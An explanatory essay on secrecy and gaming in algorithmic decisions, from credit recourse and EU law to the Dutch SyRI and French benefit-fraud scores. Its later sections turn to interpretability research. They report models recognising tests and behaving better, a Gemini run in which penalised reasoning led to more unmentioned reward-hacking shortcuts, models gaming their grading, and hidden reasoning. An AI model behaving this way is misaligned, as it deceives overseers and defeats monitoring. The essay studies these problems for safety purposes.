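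This formula penalizes people heavily for going too far, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often LIME would harm real customers. The simulated people also trusted the approximation completely, whereas a real driver might make a small change first and ask for another quote.

Vo and colleagues' remedy is to recommend a specific change and state exactly what the model would predict afterwards. The driver can then compare the saving with the cost of the change, and ignore the recommendation if it isn't worthwhile. None of the simulated people who received such recommendations made themselves worse off, even though the researchers generated the recommendations at random. This result follows from the assumption that people either take the recommended action or do nothing.

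The recommendation keeps applicants from wasting effort but doesn't protect the lender from gaming. A lender can choose recommendations that also suit its own purposes. In a simulation based on German credit records, Vo and colleagues designed the model and the recommendations together. The model scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 with standard counterfactual explanations. The lender gained accuracy partly by giving advice that fewer applicants found worth taking. Only 84% followed the new recommendations, while all of them followed the standard ones.

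### Examples that don't reveal the cutoff

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose showing people anonymised examples of accepted and refused applications but leaving out those close to the cutoff. Only applicants near the cutoff can change a decision by falsifying their application slightly, so they are the ones the lender needs to keep uncertain.

Suppose a lender has a secret cutoff of 600, and an applicant with 595 points could fake another 10. The applicant thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest refused example and the lowest accepted one:

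| Highest refused example | Lowest accepted example | Chance of acceptance with 595 points, according to the applicant | Chance with 605 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | 610 | 25% | 75% |
| 500 | 700 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

With the first pair of examples, faking 10 points seems to add 50 percentage points to the chance of a loan. With the second pair it adds only 5, which may not be worth the trouble. The lender should therefore leave out just enough examples to make gaming unattractive, and publish the rest.

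Yan and Zhang proved that, for a simple class of linear models and under strict assumptions about the applicants, leaving out more examples never makes people more certain about cases near the boundary. They also constructed cases outside these conditions where it does. On real credit card default records with simulated applicants, leaving out a small share of the examples reduced certainty quickly, and leaving out more had little further effect. With a neural network, leaving out examples could not prevent the worst cases of gaming when applicants knew exactly how the lender had trained the network.

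This method gives the least help to the people who could benefit most from an explanation. The applicant with 595 points might be able to improve their finances enough to deserve a loan, but learns only that people with 500 points fail and people with 700 succeed. Yan and Zhang found that leaving out examples also affected some groups more than others.

Counterfactual explanations have been called "a non-starter" for a lender that has to prevent manipulation, because each one reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. If a model multiplies 16 numbers by fixed weights and compares the total with a cutoff, 16 sufficiently different points are enough to reconstruct the whole rule, and a broker could collect that many from clients. But refused applicants may have a right to this kind of information under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, and advice that makes someone a better borrower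 does little harm.

### When advice stops working

Good advice can become bad if many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. In its records, good programmers often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company might therefore advise a rejected applicant to get a master's degree or contribute to GitHub more often.

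Software can generate daily GitHub contributions. If many applicants use it, GitHub activity will stop predicting skill, and the company's next model may ignore it and again reject applicants who followed the advice. A degree is safer because studying for it teaches people something about programming, so it should continue to predict skill.

Even advice to improve can fail, as König and colleagues show with an example that works out like this for 200 applicants:

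1. Half of them have a degree. All 100 of these are active on GitHub, and 55 are qualified.
2. Of the 100 without a degree, 45 are qualified and active on GitHub. The other 55 are neither, so the company rejects them and advises them to get a degree.
3. All 55 follow the advice and become active on GitHub. The degree makes 10 of them qualified.
4. The company now sees 155 people with a degree and GitHub activity, of whom 65 are qualified. This is only 42%, so a new model that requires at least a 50% chance rejects them all.

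The degree did help, but the company had given the advice to people who were weaker in ways its records didn't show. Once they had degrees, the company couldn't distinguish them from the original graduates, who also lost their chance of an interview.

König and colleagues proved that advice to change only the causes of the outcome stays valid under certain assumptions about the unrecorded factors. They also tested advice on simulated data and on a model of first-year college grades. In the college test, the share of people accepted after following standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% once the model was retrained. It didn't fall for people who followed advice designed to improve their real qualifications. The researchers had made the causes harder to change than the proxies, so standard methods always recommended changing a proxy. The test therefore shows that such advice can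 fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

One recommendation is to give only advice that makes people more qualified, which requires knowing which actions cause that improvement. A lender that lacks this knowledge could at least promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changes the model. It would then bear the cost if the advice encouraged gaming, so it would have a reason to choose the advice carefully.

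### Laws that allow or require secrecy

Some laws require an explanation but allow a company to withhold details that would help people cheat. EU Regulation 2019/1150 covers search engines and platforms that businesses use to reach consumers, such as hotel booking sites. Platforms must describe the main factors in their rankings and how much each matters, as the law firm BDK Advokati explains in *P2B Regulation has teeth*. But Article 5(6) lets them withhold their algorithms and any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

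A platform can't meet the "reasonable certainty" standard just by saying that manipulation is possible. Even when the exception applies, the platform must still name the main factors. A booking site might have to disclose that guest reviews affect its ranking, but not how it detects fake reviews.

The European Commission proposed repealing this regulation in November 2025, in the same package that proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. However, the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation's definitions, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. The member governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 5(6) remained in force at that point.

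Anti-money-laundering law forbids some disclosures. Under Article 39 of the EU's 2015 directive, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them to the authorities or is investigating them for money laundering. A customer who found out could move the money or destroy evidence.

This rule keeps secret whether a report exists, not how a model works. A bank can tell all its customers that it looks for unusual cash deposits, but it can't tell a particular customer that their deposits have led to a report. The secrecy harms innocent people, who can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. Someone else, such as a supervisor, therefore has to check how often the bank's suspicions are wrong.

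Decision-makers also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with gaming:

- A model may be a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg imagine that Amazon has a perfect model for finding the best engineers. It would have good reason to hide the model's workings from Google, but little reason to hide its data sources.
- Competitors may be able to copy a model without seeing inside it, by collecting enough of its outputs or explanations and training their own model to imitate them.
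- Training data may contain private information. Even an anonymised example of a refused application could identify someone with an unusual job in a small town.

Different reasons for withholding an explanation call for different precautions. A confidential audit can protect a trade secret or a rule that people could game, but it exposes private records to the auditor, who may need only summaries of them. A company that fears copying can limit how many explanations one person requests. Inputs that are easy to fake are a risk even for a company with no competitors.

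### The Dutch fraud detection system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible benefit or tax fraud. It linked up to 17 categories of data from different public bodies. Each warning sign added points, and rarer signs added more. Anyone above a cutoff became a potential case for investigation.

The government refused to disclose the warning signs or the model, because people could then adjust their behaviour. Several organisations sued, arguing among other things that SyRI used deep learning to search indiscriminately through people's data. The government replied that it used a simple decision tree to compare existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it couldn't check the government's description, because the government had not given even the judges verifiable information.

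The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system. It nevertheless ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. The government said an inspectorate had validated the model, but the court had no way to examine the validation. People also had no right to be told that SyRI had flagged them, although the resulting report could stay on file for two years.

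The government had used SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would treat people as suspicious because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could check whether it did. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI and was not persuaded that the government had to hide how the model worked.

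The fear of gaming was probably reasonable for some of the warning signs. One was claiming social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple, and someone who knew this could make the two claims match. But the government itself had given this example in court, and lawmakers had published others, such as having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. The risk of gaming was also no reason to hide the validation results, which wouldn't have helped anyone avoid detection.

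### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a score to help choose which households to inspect. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the code, and the agency refused to release the version then in use, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. It released older versions, which the group published in 2023. Low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised a household's score. In October 2024, La Quadrature, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

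Most of these factors would be difficult or pointless to fake. The agency already knows who receives a disability benefit because it pays the benefit. People would have to give up work or move house to change some of the other factors. A claimant could misreport their income, but the agency can check it against tax records. The score was also designed to find overpayments, many of which result from honest mistakes, and people can't hide a mistake they don't know they have made.

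An agency can release old versions of its model so that outsiders can examine them without seeing the current one. This prevents gaming only to the extent that the model has since changed, but the more it has changed, the less the old version shows about how the agency treats people now. An auditor with confidential access to the current version could check whether it still penalises disabled people who work.

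## Is interpretability needed to know that a language model is safe, and should training use it?

An auditor with the current version of a benefits score can recalculate it for any household and see what each fact added. With the same access to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, the auditor sees billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. The developer still has to decide whether the model is safe to release. One worry is that the model may be *misaligned*, meaning that it acts on aims its developers didn't intend, and may deceive people about those aims.

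A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mammograms don't have this problem, since they are the same in a trial as in ordinary use, so the medical case for relying on tests applies only partly to language models. Developers also have two other kinds of evidence. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can also record the activity inside a model while it works, and change that activity to see what happens.

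### A test score of zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's usual tests before its release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic then calculated the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts. This difference was a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that roughly represented the model's awareness of being in a test. When the researchers subtracted this vector from the model's activity and repeated the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

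The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activity can have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers ruling these out a core difficulty of such work. Still, the researchers had shown that the original 0% was unreliable, even though they understood very little of how the model worked.

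### The case for looking inside

Cases like this support an argument that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, because a deceitful model would behave well when people were watching. He compared testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

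Amodei wants something more like a brain scan that would be very likely to find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's researchers have made some progress towards one. In the model Claude 3 Sonnet, they found more than 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They have also traced some of the steps between features. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

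Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. In a more practical exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find a planted fault, but not how often they would find one that arose by itself.

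Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027.

### What a clean scan would show

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that it was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued that it wasn't. He accepted that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but thought that people who cited those flaws to argue for interpretability were overlooking equally deep flaws in interpretability itself. The tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what happens inside a model to check their explanations against. Nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand to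 rule out deception, whether 90% or 99.99%. Nanda therefore thinks interpretability might show that a model is misaligned, but that finding no sign of misalignment is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Some invented figures show why the two results differ so much. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a hidden fault, *d* the chance that a scan finds a fault that is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a fault is

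*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%, *d* is 60% and *f* is 1%. A scan that finds something raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 87%, but one that finds nothing lowers it only to 4.3%. For a clean result to lower it to 0.1%, the scan would have to find more than 99% of faults. The developer would also have to know that the scan was this sensitive, and testing it on planted faults gives only a rough estimate of how well it finds real ones.

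An interpretability scan that misses 40% of faults can still be useful. If a behavioural test also misses 40%, and its misses are unrelated to the scan's, only 16% of faults will get past both. If both always miss the same faults, the scan adds nothing. Nanda argues for interpretability on the grounds that its mistakes should differ somewhat from those of other methods. This seems a better reason to fund it than the hope of certainty, and it is compatible with most of Amodei's case, since Amodei also says that every advance helps to some degree.

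### A turn to practical problems

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with the results of such research, including its own.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method that trains a second model to break up the first model's activity into separate concepts. The team mainly measured how accurately the second model could reconstruct that activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a given score implied about how well anyone understood the first model. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built from these concepts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The method was more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

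The team now starts from a task whose result it can check and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. Its main example is Sonnet 4.5, where a steering vector from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader objected that it is almost impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on task results, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model.

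The team's choice of tasks partly answers the second objection, because some of them do test understanding. In one, researchers give a model a secret goal and see whether colleagues can discover it. In another, they try to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. A wrong account of the model will usually fail such a test. The first objection is harder to meet, and the team doesn't claim that everyone should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks. It calls this one bet among several.

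### Are the neurons readable after all?

The ambitious bet looked better to some people in October 2026. A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into one number and passes it on. Researchers had long found most neurons hard to understand. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, known as superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

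Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this explanation and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly a mistake. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the early image model had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with later improvements to its design, but with the same size and data, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained smaller versions. Their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they should mix more unrelated concepts together.

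Cammarata split the activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into two halves, positive and negative, and counted them separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

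The two figures aren't directly comparable, because both the models and the tools have changed since then. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two or three.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think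 it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce a particular answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A bigger model may be cleaner in Cammarata's sense and still be harder to follow, as a linear model is when it has too many inputs.

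Even a small unexplained remainder matters to someone looking for a hidden fault. A network with a million neurons has two million halves, so if 2% to 4% are unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 halves.

Readable neurons could be useful well before anyone understands a whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. These results favour Google DeepMind's approach of judging each tool by what it can do, since the neurons were mediocre for detecting harmful text but promising for auditing.

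### What developers' safety reports rely on

A developer can argue that a model is safe without interpreting it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, assesses the risk of losing control partly from what the model can do. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concludes that people remain involved even where parts of that research are becoming automated. If this is correct, some dangers are less likely whatever the model's aims are.

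The report also assesses alignment separately, covering cheating and overreach. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) write that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These findings about behaviour are only as reliable as the tests, and the report discusses whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

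Interpretability mattered more in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, where it overturned a reassuring result, but it did so by correcting a behavioural test. The 8% figure still measured the model's behaviour, and nobody concluded from looking at its neurons that the model was safe. This fits Nanda's view that internal evidence is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out.

Arguments that a model is safe because of what it can't do will get weaker as models improve. Developers will then have to rely more on evidence about what a model is disposed to do, and they will need stronger evidence than they have now from its behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity.

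### Why keep explanations out of training

Written reasoning is the easiest of these to read and probably also the easiest to spoil. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and gives it 10 points for each program that passes the tests. Honest attempts pass half the time, so they earn 5 points on average. A shortcut, such as copying the expected answers into the program, always passes and earns 10.

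The developer notices the model discussing shortcuts in its reasoning and deducts 6 points whenever it does so. A shortcut the model discusses now earns 4 points, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Training may therefore stop the model from mentioning shortcuts without stopping it from taking them. The deduction would discourage a shortcut only if the model couldn't take it without first working it out in writing.

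Dragan and Popa report that in one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning.

A passage from the safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, then for every 100 at the start the figures would be:

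| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, when the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and not part of training any model that Google released. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the additional shortcuts.

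A model's reasoning may not be a faithful record even if developers don't train on it. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. Keeping explanations out of training removes one reason for them to mislead, but developers still have to check them against what the model does.

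### The case for training with interpretability

Looking inside a model has little point if developers never act on what they find. Amodei compares interpretability to the scans a doctor takes before prescribing a drug and again afterwards to see how the treatment is going. In this comparison, developers use what they find to decide how to change the model, but training doesn't reward the model for good interpretability results.

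Even this selects somewhat for faults the scan can't find, if developers keep retraining until the scan is clean. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of removing a fault, a 10% chance of leaving it where the scan can't find it, and a 60% chance of leaving it visible. A developer who retrains until the scan is clean will have removed the fault in 75% of cases and left it undetected in the other 25%. Rewarding clean scans directly would probably make undetected faults more common. A different scan that wasn't used in the retraining could catch some of them.

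Supporters of using interpretability in training can reply that every other training signal has the same defect. Developers already reward models for answers that people approve of, which also rewards answers that only look good. Refusing to use internal evidence doesn't solve this problem, and may leave developers with a worse training target. If lying has a recognisable internal pattern, penalising that pattern might discourage lies that a human grader would never notice.

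Developers can also use internal evidence in training without rewarding a model for passing a check. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind lists preventing this without changing the training data as a good practical test for interpretability. A developer might, for example, suppress the internal pattern linked to the wider misbehaviour during training, so that the model learns the task without it. This doesn't reward the model for disguising the pattern, although the model might still learn the wider misbehaviour by another route.

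Shone and Dunlap provide evidence for both sides. They examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such training lowers a model's accuracy on questions about the subject, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Training towards a measurable target had again improved the measurement more than what it stood for. They could see this partly because they looked at neurons, which the training did not target.

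The case against training on interpretability signals is therefore strongest for the chain of thought. It is easy to read, any developer can use it, and Google's accident shows how quickly a penalty can make it less informative. Experiments with training on internal activity seem worthwhile on models that nobody plans to release, as long as developers keep some interpretability tools out of the training and use them only to check the result. Otherwise, they would have no way to find out whether the training worked.

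### Reasoning that users can't see

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought but withheld the raw text. It did this partly because it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, and so didn't want to train the model to make that text polite or compliant. Untrained reasoning may contain things a company wouldn't want to show its customers. If that reasoning were public, the company would have a motive to clean it up, which could make it useless for monitoring.

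OpenAI also mentioned competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the reasoning. This commercial reason has nothing to do with safety, but it leads to the same policy, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counts.

In either case, users pay for reasoning they can't read and can't find the step where an answer went wrong. A summary is a kind of post-hoc explanation and may leave out that step. The problem is more serious if a lender uses such a model to refuse someone a loan. European law requires an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied, and the lender may have seen only the summary. Outside researchers also have to trust the developer's account of what the hidden text contains, although a developer could show it to independent evaluators in confidence.

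Developers can still read reasoning that they hide from users, but a newer worry is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. In general, a network with recurrent depth runs its activity through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it produces any text. If less of the reasoning is in words, developers will depend more on the methods for inspecting a model's internals that Nanda considers unreliable.

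*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra does appear to reason less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, so officials should hear about a decline even if users never see the reasoning.
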